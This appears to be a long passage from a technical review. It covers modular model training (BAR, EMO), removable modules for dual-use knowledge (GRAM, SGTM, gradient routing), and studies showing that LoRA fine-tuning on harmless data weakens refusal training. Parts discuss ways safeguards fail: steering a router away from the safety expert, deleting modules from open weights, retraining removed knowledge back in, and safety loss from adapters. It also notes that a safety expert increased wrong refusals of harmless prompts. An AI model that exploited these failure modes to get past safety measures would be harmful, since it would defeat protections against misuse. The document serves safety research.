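FlexOlmo adds knowledge to a model in pretraining. Morrison and colleagues designed BAR to add skills to a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and some of those skills require reinforcement learning. As in FlexOlmo, each new expert trains beside a frozen copy of the original expert. Unlike FlexOlmo, BAR unfreezes the shared layers in stages, with attention last, and averages them across the runs after training. Each new expert starts from the model's weights before post-training. The tool-use and safety experts get only supervised fine-tuning, while the other two also go through mid-training and reinforcement learning. The router trains last, on 5% of the supervised fine-tuning data, sampled from all subjects.

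The supervised stage has to include general instruction data. When the mathematics expert was trained on mathematics alone, the two-expert model containing it scored 15.7 on chat, compared with 40.9 when general data was mixed in. Both models included the frozen anchor, so the anchor alone was not enough to preserve chat performance.

Averaging the shared weights did little damage, possibly because the attention layers had hardly changed. The mathematics score was 55.8 in the two-expert model and 56.2 in the joined one, and the safety score went from 94.6 to 94.0. The attention layers were trained only during reinforcement learning, at a learning rate 1,500 times lower than in mid-training. In the failed merger, by contrast, mid-training had changed all the weights before the developer averaged them.

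The table compares BAR with other ways of adding the same four skills. The overall score averages seven categories, three of which appear here.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |
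| BTX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 93.9 |
| Further post-training on all subjects | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 93.1 |
| Averaging, without mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 78.5 |
| Averaging, with mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.1 |

BAR outperforms retraining without mid-training, but that lead can't be attributed to the modules alone, because BAR's mathematics and code experts had mid-training. Compared with retraining that includes mid-training, which is a closer match, BAR scores 1.4 points lower overall and almost ten points lower on code. However, with BAR a developer doesn't need the original pretraining checkpoint or a new run over all the data.

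BAR is also much bigger than the original model. Five experts at this scale have about 25 billion weights in total. The reported scores were measured with all five experts active for every token, so each token passes through more than three times as many weights as in the original. The overall score is 48.2 with four active experts and 36.8 with three.

### Replacing one expert

A developer can upgrade one skill by retraining its expert and the router. When Morrison and colleagues replaced a code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, the joined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2. No other category's score changed by more than two points in either case. Changes that small may be due to chance, since the paper lists what appears to be the same finished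 model twice, with scores of 50.8 and 46.0 on one coding test.

BAR saves more compute as the number of upgrades grows. A developer who adds five subjects one at a time, retraining on everything each time, does the equivalent of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 single-subject training runs. BAR needs five runs, though each takes somewhat more compute because the model in training has two experts. A new anchor cancels the saving, because the developer has to retrain all the experts to fit it.

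### When a frozen base is too rigid

FlexOlmo keeps the shared layers frozen, which worked in pretraining but failed in post-training, so BAR unfreezes them. One experiment trained a model to call software functions in a format with new special tokens. With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model without that training. With the input and output matrices unfrozen, it scored 46.4. The reason is fairly clear, since frozen matrices can't learn vectors for the new tokens.

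The failure in reinforcement learning is harder to explain. Morrison and colleagues describe the reward on mathematics problems as completely flat when all shared layers were frozen. Their explanation, that post-training has to change attention as well as stored knowledge, is a hypothesis, because the successful runs unfroze every shared weight and so didn't isolate the effect of attention.

Other results make the hypothesis less certain. Thinking Machines found that, in supervised training, adapters on the feed-forward networks alone learned about as well as adapters on every matrix. Morris and colleagues obtained gains from reinforcement learning by training only 13 weights on a frozen base, so a frozen base and a small number of trainable weights do not by themselves prevent such gains.

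BAR's experts started from weights that predate post-training but sat among attention layers from the finished model. This combination may be unusual, and reinforcement learning may have been needed to fit the two together. Starting the expert from the finished model's weights, with the attention layers still frozen, would test this. Adding a LoRA adapter to the attention matrices would also be useful, because it changes how attention behaves without changing the base. Until someone runs such tests, the result is evidence against modules that can act only through feed-forward networks, and much weaker evidence against frozen bases in general.

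Unfreezing the shared weights makes an expert's training harder to remove, a drawback that benchmark scores don't measure. In FlexOlmo, deleting an expert removes every weight that its data trained. BAR's shared weights, however, are an average that includes changes from the individual runs, so deleting the mathematics expert would leave some effects of mathematics training in the attention layers, and deleting the safety expert would leave some of the safety run's changes in the input and output matrices. The developer could remove these effects only by averaging again without the deleted expert's run and retraining the router.

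### What the safety expert adds

When Morrison and colleagues added experts one by one, the model with mathematics, code and tool use scored 74.9 on safety. Adding the safety expert raised this to 94.0, while the mathematics and code scores stayed about the same. So a developer can train refusals in a separate run and add them to a model that already has other skills.

The safety score combines five tests. Four mainly measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, and their average rose from 68.9 to 95.5 once the model had the safety expert. The fifth uses harmless prompts that look suspicious. The share of these that the model handled correctly fell from 98.8% to 88.0%, so it wrongly refused about ten times as often.

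This also qualifies BAR's small lead in safety over retraining without mid-training. The retrained model averaged 91.4 on the four harmful-request tests and got 98.8% of the harmless prompts right. BAR refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. Morrison and colleagues attribute its higher total to modular training, in which the safety expert does not go through later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. That may be right, but a general tendency to refuse more would also have raised the total.

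The safety expert accounted for only part of the joined model's safety. Adding the mathematics expert alone raised the safety score from the original model's 51.3 to 69.5. The general instruction data seems to be responsible. The two-expert model with the mathematics expert scored 72.7 on safety when that expert's training mix included the data, and 43.2 when the expert trained on mathematics only. The score of 43.2 is below the original model's, even though the anchor expert was still present with unchanged weights.

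A router could undo the benefit by giving the safety expert a small share on the requests that need it. The paper does not test this. In the main setting, all five experts process every token, so the router can reduce the safety expert's share but can't skip it. Morrison and colleagues also trained routers that use fewer experts per token. The safety score was 94.5 with four active experts, 91.9 with two and 86.5 with one.

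These figures are reassuring about ordinary use, because a router that picks a single expert must often have been able to pick a different one. But the paper does not report which experts handled the harmful prompts. The researchers also did not switch off the safety expert in the finished model or search for prompts that steer the router away from it. The 74.9 is the nearest available estimate of how safe the model would be without that expert, and it comes from a model that never had one. Anyone with the weights could test the model with the safety expert switched off, and could just as easily delete the expert permanently.

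### Modules that form without labels

With FlexOlmo and BAR, someone must decide in advance what the experts are for. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead lets groups of experts form during pretraining. Its model has 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer, of which eight process each token. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, neighbouring tokens go to quite different experts, so even a narrow task uses most of them.

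EMO relies on the fact that one document usually has one subject. For each training document, the router averages its expert probabilities over all the tokens and keeps the *d* experts with the highest averages. Every token in the document must then choose its experts from this pool:

$$\text{pool} = \text{top } d \text{ of } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Here *p*<sub>t</sub> is the list of probabilities for token *t*, and *T* is the number of tokens. Wang and colleagues draw *d* at random for each document because a model trained with one pool size did badly when they later kept a different number of experts.

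Training normally includes a penalty for uneven use of experts. Developers usually compute it over a few documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of one document towards many experts instead of keeping them within the document's pool. Wang and colleagues therefore had to compute it over many documents, so that the documents together use all the experts while each keeps to its own pool.

To cut EMO down for a subject such as physics, a developer runs a few examples through it, ranks the experts by the average probability the router assigns them, and keeps only the highest-ranked ones. A single prompt with worked examples was enough to choose a good set. EMO lost about 1 percentage point when it kept 25% of its experts and about 3 points when it kept 12.5%. A standard mixture of experts trained on the same data lost 10 and 15 points at those sizes. With all its experts, EMO scored about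 the same as the standard model on general knowledge and one or two points lower on several other tests.

These losses are more serious than they look because the small model's score is low to begin with. It answers only 42.8% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, so losing 3 points would erase about a sixth of its margin over guessing. The contrast with the standard model is still large, and the groups correspond to subjects. Ai2's *EMO* (2026) describes clusters for health, US politics, and film and music, whereas the standard model's clusters were for prepositions and definite articles.

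EMO trains all its experts together on pooled data. This suits a developer who wants to ship a smaller model for one field, but it doesn't work for a hospital that has to train its own expert while keeping its records on site.

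## Can a capability be confined to weights that are removed at deployment?

In small research models, a capability can largely be confined to weights that are later removed. If a developer directs what the model learns about a subject into a separate module and later deletes that module, the model predicts text on the subject about as badly as a model that never trained on it. The experiments behind this finding used models of at most 5 billion weights and measured only text prediction, so they do not show that deleting a module would stop a highly capable model from helping someone do harm.

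### One model, several levels of access

Some knowledge is *dual-use*, such as virology that could help someone design either a vaccine or a pathogen. Because refusal training and output filters leave such knowledge in the weights, developers also reserve some models for vetted customers. Roland and colleagues consider this restriction too coarse, because a customer gets either everything the model can do or a model that is weaker in every area.

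They propose controlling access one subject at a time. A vetted biosecurity lab would use a model with its virology module switched on, and everyone else would use the same model without it. Training a separately filtered model for each combination of permitted subjects would give the same control, but four sensitive subjects would require 2⁴ = 16 models, while a modular model could cover every combination after one training run.

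Removing a module removes a model's capability in a subject only if the module contains nearly everything the model learned from that subject's data. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a module, because every example can change every weight.

### Choosing which weights an example can change

Training finds out how to change each weight by passing an error signal backwards through the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply this signal by factors that depend on the example. For a unit *v* whose output goes to several later units *u*, the signal becomes

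$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

where *L* is the error. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks one path, so the example can't change weights whose only route to the output runs along it. The model still uses all its weights to make the prediction.

Cloud and colleagues tried to confine virology knowledge to removable weights in a model with 0.7 billion weights. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", and routed the training signals from those tokens to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous-biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. A little more training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After the researchers had also tried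 to train the biology back in, error was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology texts, compared with 0.03 on web text.

The effect extended beyond the chosen words. When the researchers left those 20 tokens out of the score, the biology error was still 0.17 above its original level. They call their explanation *absorption*. Once training on the labelled words has built useful virology features in the reserved units, the model also uses those features on unlabelled virology text. Its predictions there are already fairly good, so little error remains to train other weights to do the same thing.

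Absorption would give routing an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. If a filter misses a document, the whole network can learn from it, whereas routing confines much of that learning to the part that the developer will delete. Cloud and colleagues tested this on children's stories, trying to remove a model's ability to write about forests and trees. Routing worked better than filtering whenever some of the forest and tree stories lacked labels, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

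### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage with a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and feed-forward units for the sensitive subject and treats training text in three ways.

| Training text | Weights used to predict | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the sensitive subject | All | Reserved weights only |
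| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as other subjects | Shared weights only | Shared weights only |

The procedure in the last row trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does less harm. SGTM also blocks updates at a different point than Cloud and colleagues' method does. It computes every update normally and then discards the ones for shared weights. Cloud and colleagues cut the error signal as it passed through the network, which distorted the updates to earlier layers and still let sensitive text change some shared matrices.

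Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They also trained two comparison models, one without the biology articles and another that also lacked medicine, chemistry and environmental science. After the reserved weights were deleted, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either comparison model at any given level of general performance, even though it had trained on the biology articles they lacked. This is probably because biology scattered through other articles had also gone into the reserved weights. SGTM needed about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

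The researchers also measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the shared weights. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories and removed the labels from a fifth of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, which gives a leakage of

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

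For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With removable weights, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Spanish is much easier to tell from English than virology is from medicine, so these figures may be optimistic for dual-use subjects.

### GRAM step by step

GRAM, the method of Roland and colleagues, works as follows:

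1. The developer adds the modules before pretraining. In the 800-million-weight model, the core's feed-forward network has 6,400 units per layer and each of the four modules has 640. Over 24 layers, one module has 49 million weights.
2. Each batch of training text carries a subject label, which sets a switch *m*<sub>i</sub> to 0 or 1 for every module. The layer adds up the outputs of whatever is switched on:

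$$h_{out} = E_{core}(h_{in}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{in})$$

3. The label also decides which weights the error may change. Sensitive text only sometimes updates the core, and general text occasionally runs with a random module.
4. At deployment, the server switches on the modules that a customer may use. For a public release, the developer can delete the others from the file.

The model has no learned router, so the server alone determines which modules run, and a prompt cannot switch one on. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the work for general readers, describes the core as frozen whenever the model trains on dual-use text. In the main experiment, the core was frozen for only half of the dual-use batches.

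### Scoring what remains

Roland and colleagues score each model by its *compute ratio*. They first train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record how its prediction error falls. For a given subject, the score of another model is then

$$\frac{\text{training steps after which the baseline reached that model's error}}{\text{training steps in the baseline's full run}}$$

Suppose the baseline's error on virology text is 2.74 after 6,000 steps and 2.60 after its full 10,000. A GRAM model with an error of 2.74 without its virology module scores 6,000/10,000 = 0.6. A model that matches the fully trained baseline scores 1, and a better model can score above 1.

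In this example, a score of 0.6 corresponds to an error only about 5% higher than the baseline's, because error falls slowly late in training, so the score doesn't mean that 40% of the knowledge is gone. A developer also can't expect a score near 0, since grammar and general science help a model predict virology papers even if it has never seen one. The standard for comparison is therefore a model trained on data with those papers filtered out.

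### Stories and dual-use subjects

In the first experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million weights on children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, LoRA adapters on a filtered base, and MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be uncertain about the unwanted topics. The last column gives the scores after they tried to train the removed topics back in.

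| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within about two hundredths of filtering in every column. The difference also shows in the generated text. Given a test story that began with a boy hearing a strange whirring noise outside his home, GRAM continued with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was deleted.

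LoRA probably scored low on removed topics partly because its base was weaker at stories in general, not only because its adapters were removed. All the methods except filtering had the same total computation, and LoRA had to divide it between the base and the adapters.

GRAM trades off removal against quality. When text on the four topics never updated the core, the score was 0.88 on topics kept and 0.69 on topics removed. When that text always updated the core, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89, and retraining brought the removed topics back to 0.97. Using random modules on general text also affects the core's scores. Without them, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but only 0.87 with a module running. When every general batch included a module, the core came to depend on the modules and scored 0.79 by itself.

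The second experiment was closer to the intended use. The researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. The general data included scientific papers in the same format as most of the sensitive papers, so the researchers could be fairly confident they were measuring subject knowledge rather than familiarity with the layout of a paper.

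GRAM's scores were again close to those of filtering on general text, the retained subjects and the removed subjects. Its modules also worked at partial strength. As the researchers increased the virology module's strength from zero, the virology score rose steadily to 0.98, while the score on general text stayed the same. A provider could in principle offer partial access, but nobody yet knows what a half-strength virology module would mean for safety.

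When the researchers tried to train the removed subjects back in, GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. SGTM gave a similar result on Wikipedia, where restoring biology took as much retraining as it did with the stricter filter, and seven times as much as it did when biology had been suppressed after training. Some of SGTM's resistance may come from the model being slightly weaker overall, since its later recovery resembled that of a filtered model with equal general performance. Roland and colleagues tested only a limited attacker, and they expect that one with much more data or computing power could partially restore the removed subjects even in filtered models.

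### Does removal improve with scale?

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and used more data for the larger ones. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects, whether the method was filtering, GRAM or LoRA. The researchers suspect that small models improve on specialist papers mostly by learning general language, which filtering leaves intact. They think larger models get more of their improvement from learning the subject itself, so they lose more when its data is removed.

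This result is relative to a baseline, and the researchers caution in their summary that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. If danger depends on what a model can do, a growing gap from the baseline does not guarantee that the larger model is safer.

Larger models also resisted retraining better, but the test became easier to pass as models grew, because the retraining sample stayed at about half a million tokens per subject. That was about a fifth of the subject's original training data for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. The result is therefore more relevant to an attacker with a fixed amount of text than to one whose resources grow with the model.

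The largest GRAM model also scored higher than expected on the virology it was meant to keep, which the researchers attribute to extra repetition of the sensitive text in training. To save memory, the software processes a large batch in pieces and adds up their updates. In the smaller GRAM runs, this mixed updates from general text into the modules and diluted what they learned, so the researchers showed the sensitive text three or four times as often to compensate. They fixed the mixing for the 5-billion-weight model but kept the extra repetition, and they plot their own guess at the correct score. The two largest sizes had only one run each, so the trend at those sizes is uncertain.

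### LoRA on a filtered base

A developer can get much of this with a simpler method than GRAM, which is to pretrain a base with the sensitive subjects filtered out, freeze it, and train a LoRA adapter for each subject on a mixture of that subject and general text. Deleting an adapter restores the filtered base exactly. In the dual-use experiment, this method did about as well as GRAM, and its results were as close to those of filtering as GRAM's were, in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

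These conditions suited LoRA. Each adapter had 49 million weights, the same as a GRAM module, and learned from 40 million tokens. By Thinking Machines' rough count of bits, the adapter had more capacity than that data required. The experiment therefore didn't test whether an adapter has enough capacity to learn a subject at the scale of pretraining.

The shape of the module seems to make little difference. In a comparison at 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues trained LoRA matrices by the GRAM method and small feed-forward networks by the adapter method. The scores depended on the training method and hardly at all on the kind of module.

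GRAM did better than LoRA when a customer needed several subjects at once. With all four modules on, GRAM's virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, whereas adding up all four LoRA adapters lowered the scores in every category. The drop looks like the interference that affects other sums of separately trained changes, but GRAM's modules had never run together in training either, so separate training alone doesn't explain the difference. Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation, though training with a random module may have made GRAM's core less sensitive to corrections that are irrelevant to the text.

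The experiments compared GRAM only with plain addition of adapters, but a developer using LoRA has other options, such as training an extra adapter for each combination of two or more subjects. Four subjects would require 11 more adapters. Training them takes little compute compared with pretraining, but the number of extra adapters roughly doubles with each added subject.

GRAM also had an advantage when the researchers hid half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text, so the base learned the sensitive subjects from it. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained all the weights. After deletion, it scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, against 0.85 for each of the other two methods. Its score on general text was slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

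This large gap fits the idea of absorption. However, the researchers ran the test on a model with 400 million weights and had to redesign GRAM for it, cutting each module from about 10% of an ordinary feed-forward network's width to 1.25%. They also hid labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a few hazardous paragraphs in an otherwise harmless article, and a module may never learn to absorb a kind of text that is never labeled.

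Classifiers can also miss far less than half of the relevant documents. Shilov and colleagues mention a hazardous-biology classifier that found 98% of them, although more than half of what it flagged was harmless. With a classifier like that, GRAM's advantage might be much smaller, but it wouldn't necessarily disappear. In the Spanish experiment, SGTM gave a better trade-off than filtering even when only 1% of the Spanish lacked labels.

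LoRA on a filtered base is easier for a developer who has good labels and a few subjects that customers rarely combine, because it uses ordinary pretraining and existing serving software. GRAM makes more sense when labels are patchy or customers need many combinations of subjects.

### Removing a single source

Copyright and privacy requests are a different problem, because a developer may need to remove any one of millions of documents. It would be impractical to give each document its own module, or its own removable expert like those FlexOlmo gives data owners. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead let documents share neurons in different combinations, and call the resulting models NULLs.

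The researchers trained a 1-billion-weight model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each feed-forward layer had 500 neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 others, called *sinks*. Each article's title seeded a random number generator, which picked 100 sinks to switch on whenever the model trained on that article. Two articles therefore shared 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25 sinks on average.

Training on an article updates both the shared neurons and that article's sinks, and interference from other articles separates what the two store. When a fact appears in only one article, other articles constantly overwrite it in the shared neurons but rarely change that article's sinks. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, which leaves little error to train the shared neurons on it. A fact that many articles repeat gets enough reinforcement to stay in the shared neurons.

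To test this, Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's sinks and switched on those of the most similar article. The model mostly lost facts found only in the first article and kept those that other articles also contained. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two unlearning methods applied after training damaged related facts as fast as the targeted ones. In a second test, they treated the seven Harry Potter books as a single source. With that source's sinks off, the model had about as much knowledge of the books as one never trained on them, and it relearned them no faster.

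NULLs is meant to preserve widely shared knowledge. If a thousand papers describe the same laboratory technique, removing one paper should not remove the technique from the model. This suits a takedown request, but biosecurity requires removing the technique itself. A developer could group all the virology papers as one source, as with the Harry Potter books, but would have to choose the grouping before training.

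Permanent deletion also removes neurons that other articles use, which switching does not. Setting an article's 100 sinks to zero removes 1/80 of the pool in each layer. Since the articles' sinks are random, the share of the pool left after *k* deletions is about (79/80)<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls to half after 55 deletions. A provider that controls the server can leave the neurons in place and never switch on that combination, but someone who publishes the weights can't rely on it staying off.

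### From predicting text to preventing misuse

Access control protects against customers who lack permission, but not against a vetted customer who misuses the virology module or a thief who steals the complete model with all its modules.

Removing a module for unauthorised users removes only what the model learned from that module's data. In the dual-use experiment, the virology data consisted of papers from one biomedical archive, and anything about viruses in the general web text trained the core. A developer could include more topics in the module's data, but Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. If the module covers only weapons-specific text, a capable model may work out the rest from ordinary biology, but if it covers all of biology, most users lose a useful subject. Routing may allow a better compromise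 than filtering, but it cannot separate two tasks that need the same knowledge.

The main measure, prediction error, is also only indirect evidence about misuse. It averages over every word of a text, whereas a dangerous task might depend on a few facts or on planning over many steps. In a few chosen sentences, Roland and colleagues found that deleting the module raised the error mostly on specialist terms such as "latency" and "fission". So the module held subject knowledge, but nobody tested whether these models could carry out a task. Shilov and colleagues note that their models were too small for tests of hazardous knowledge to give meaningful results.

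A usable assistant also needs post-training, which these experiments did not include for either GRAM or LoRA. If the instruction data touches on virology, the core could learn some of what pretraining kept out of it. The developer would have to route that data too, and check that the assistant behaves properly with every combination of modules the developer offers. The largest model in the study was a small fraction of the size of leading models. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

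Finally, a model may be able to regain a capability that the developer removed. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether the method would still help once models can keep learning or work out missing knowledge. One reply argued that it would, because a user would first have to give the model a lot of information about virology, and the provider could notice this and intervene. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to users who supply the missing information in the prompt, and present the method as one layer of defence among several.

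The argument about monitoring is reasonable for a model on a company's own servers. It is weaker if the model can search the web, because the material then arrives in small pieces that the provider has to recognise as part of a larger effort. With openly released weights, no provider can monitor how the model is used, and deletion can only make misuse slower and more expensive.

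## Does the base model's safety training survive a new module?

Safety training often survives only in part. Freezing the base keeps its weights unchanged, but a new module can still change which requests the model refuses. After training on harmless data, adapted models have usually answered more harmful requests than the originals, though some became safer. The size of the loss varies widely, depending largely on the base model, the training settings and how researchers score the answers.

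### One fixed term in a changing sum

Freezing fixes only the first term of LoRA's sum, *Wx* + *BAx*, and the rest of the network receives the total. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses a request when a "refusal score" is above zero and answers it otherwise. For one harmful request, the base contributes +2.0 and the module −2.5:

$$2.0 + (-2.5) = -0.5$$

The base contributes what it did before, but the model now answers instead of refusing. In a real model, refusal depends on many directions in many layers rather than one score, but the same addition happens at every adapted matrix.

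A new module can weaken refusals even if its training data contains nothing harmful. The correction it learns from recipes and essay questions also applies to a request for a weapon if the two kinds of input share directions in the model's activations. If no training example calls for a refusal, the training error won't show that refusals are weakening.

The base model's safety behavior is preserved exactly only when the server skips the module, because the model then gives the base's own output. The same is true of activated adapters before their trigger. Neither case helps a customer whose module is on for every request.

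### Exact preservation by gating

Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, built a guarantee on this exception. They worked with an embedding model, which turns text, images and video into vectors for search. Companies store these vectors in large numbers, so even a small change in the model's output makes the stored ones unreliable. The researchers wanted to add audio to a frozen model with 2 billion weights without changing anything else, so they put a gated bottleneck adapter after each of its 28 layers:

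$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + A(h) & \text{if the input contains audio} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the gate is closed, the software returns the frozen layer's output before it does any adapter arithmetic. The model therefore performs the same operations as the base, on the same weights and in the same order, so its output is identical to the last bit. This holds however long the adapter trains. An adapter whose output only starts at zero, as LoRA's does, matches the base only until the first training step.

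The test results matched the proof. With adapters for audio and thermal images loaded, the vectors for text, ordinary images and video were identical to the base model's. Opening the thermal gate changed the output by up to 0.10, which confirmed that the thermal adapter had an effect.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only inputs that no adapter claims. If an input contains audio, the adapters act on the whole sequence, including any text in it. In an assistant built this way, a harmful request made aloud would have no guarantee of meeting the base's refusal.
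- It assumes the same numerical precision, software and batch on both sides of the comparison.
- It does not cover inputs that open two gates at once.
- It depends on the gate being right. A thermal image has the same format as an ordinary photograph, so the software cannot recognise one from its contents, and the calling program has to declare it.

Tonmoy and colleagues tested one base model, which produces vectors rather than text. The proof would also apply to a model that writes text, provided the gate stayed closed for the whole conversation. But most task modules process the same kind of input as the base. A customer-service module, for example, has to run on typed questions, and harmful requests come in the same form. Learned gates such as DISeL's stay partly open on unrelated text, so they don't preserve the base model's behavior exactly.

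### Refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using models that are now old. They trained the models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and had GPT-4 grade the replies to harmful requests. After one pass through the data with full fine-tuning, the share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies that were highly harmful rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's service, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

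Small modules have the same problem. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, a LoRA variant with different starting values, all weakened safety even when the data contained nothing harmful. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, give these rates of harmful responses after one pass through Alpaca:

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 1.4% |
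| LoRA, rank 16 | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 31.7% | 14.5% |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 23.7% | 10.1% |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 25.3% | 9.4% |

The newer model lost less of its safety, but after LoRA training it still gave harmful responses about ten times as often as before. *HyperSafe* (2026) found similar losses in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. LoRA training raised their average rate of harmful responses from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the largest increases for instruction-following and common-sense data.

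A single training run gives only a rough estimate of how much a new module weakens safety training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA modules on each of two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, after removing safety-related questions from both. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but one model complied with anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests depending on the seed. The paper describes its two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained versions. If the researchers used those, the models had much less safety training to lose.

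Other studies found smaller or opposite effects. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data raised a 3-billion-weight Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of harmless data varied so much across datasets and settings that they added harmful examples to get a stable test.

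Results were also mixed in the broadest comparison, *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025). Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues adapted four models with four small-module methods and gave 330 harmful prompts to each of 235 resulting versions. The share of safe responses fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Only Gemma-7B had a significant average decline, while Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly.

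This average understates the risk for a well-protected model. One of the four, Mistral-7B, gave safe responses to only 55% of the prompts before any training, and its developer had described no safety training for it, so it had room to improve. The average also combines different kinds of harm, so a developer who looked only at it could miss a serious loss in one category. Safety fell significantly for child abuse content, fraud, adult content and privacy violations, but rose for malware.

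### How much of the loss comes from poor training settings?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that much of the loss of safety is avoidable. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined in each update. They gave the slower settings more passes through the data so the model had time to learn. With better settings, the model answered 4.6% of harmful requests instead of 16.0%, while its score on a general test of instruction-following stayed about the same.

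Their explanation is that the original weights sit in a "safety basin", a region in which the model still refuses harmful requests. Training with small batches and large steps can move the weights out of that region. A LoRA module leaves the base weights fixed, but its product *BA* could have the same effect if it grew too large or pointed in a damaging direction.

Ablations by Qi and colleagues support the claim that training settings matter. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2's harmfulness rate was 46.4% with a high learning rate and a batch size of 16, but 15.8% with a lower learning rate and a batch size of 64. The better settings prevented about two-thirds of the increase, but the rate was still far above the original 0.3%.

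Gentle training settings may also reduce accuracy. *DataRx* (2026) found that models trained at a higher learning rate generally did better on their tasks, and it suggests that earlier studies underestimated the danger to safety training because they used low rates. A developer who picks the most accurate model may therefore pick the riskier settings. Kim and colleagues don't rule this out, because they measured usefulness with a general test rather than by accuracy on a particular customer's task.

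The effect of longer training is uncertain. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% after one pass through the data to 23.0% after five, but both were far above the starting rate. In Fraser and colleagues' runs, harmfulness kept rising or stayed level. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that longer training on mathematics and code gradually increased unsafe answers, while a study from June 2026, described below, generally found an early loss of safety followed by recovery. These experiments used different models, data and learning rates, so they don't support a general rule about when to stop training.

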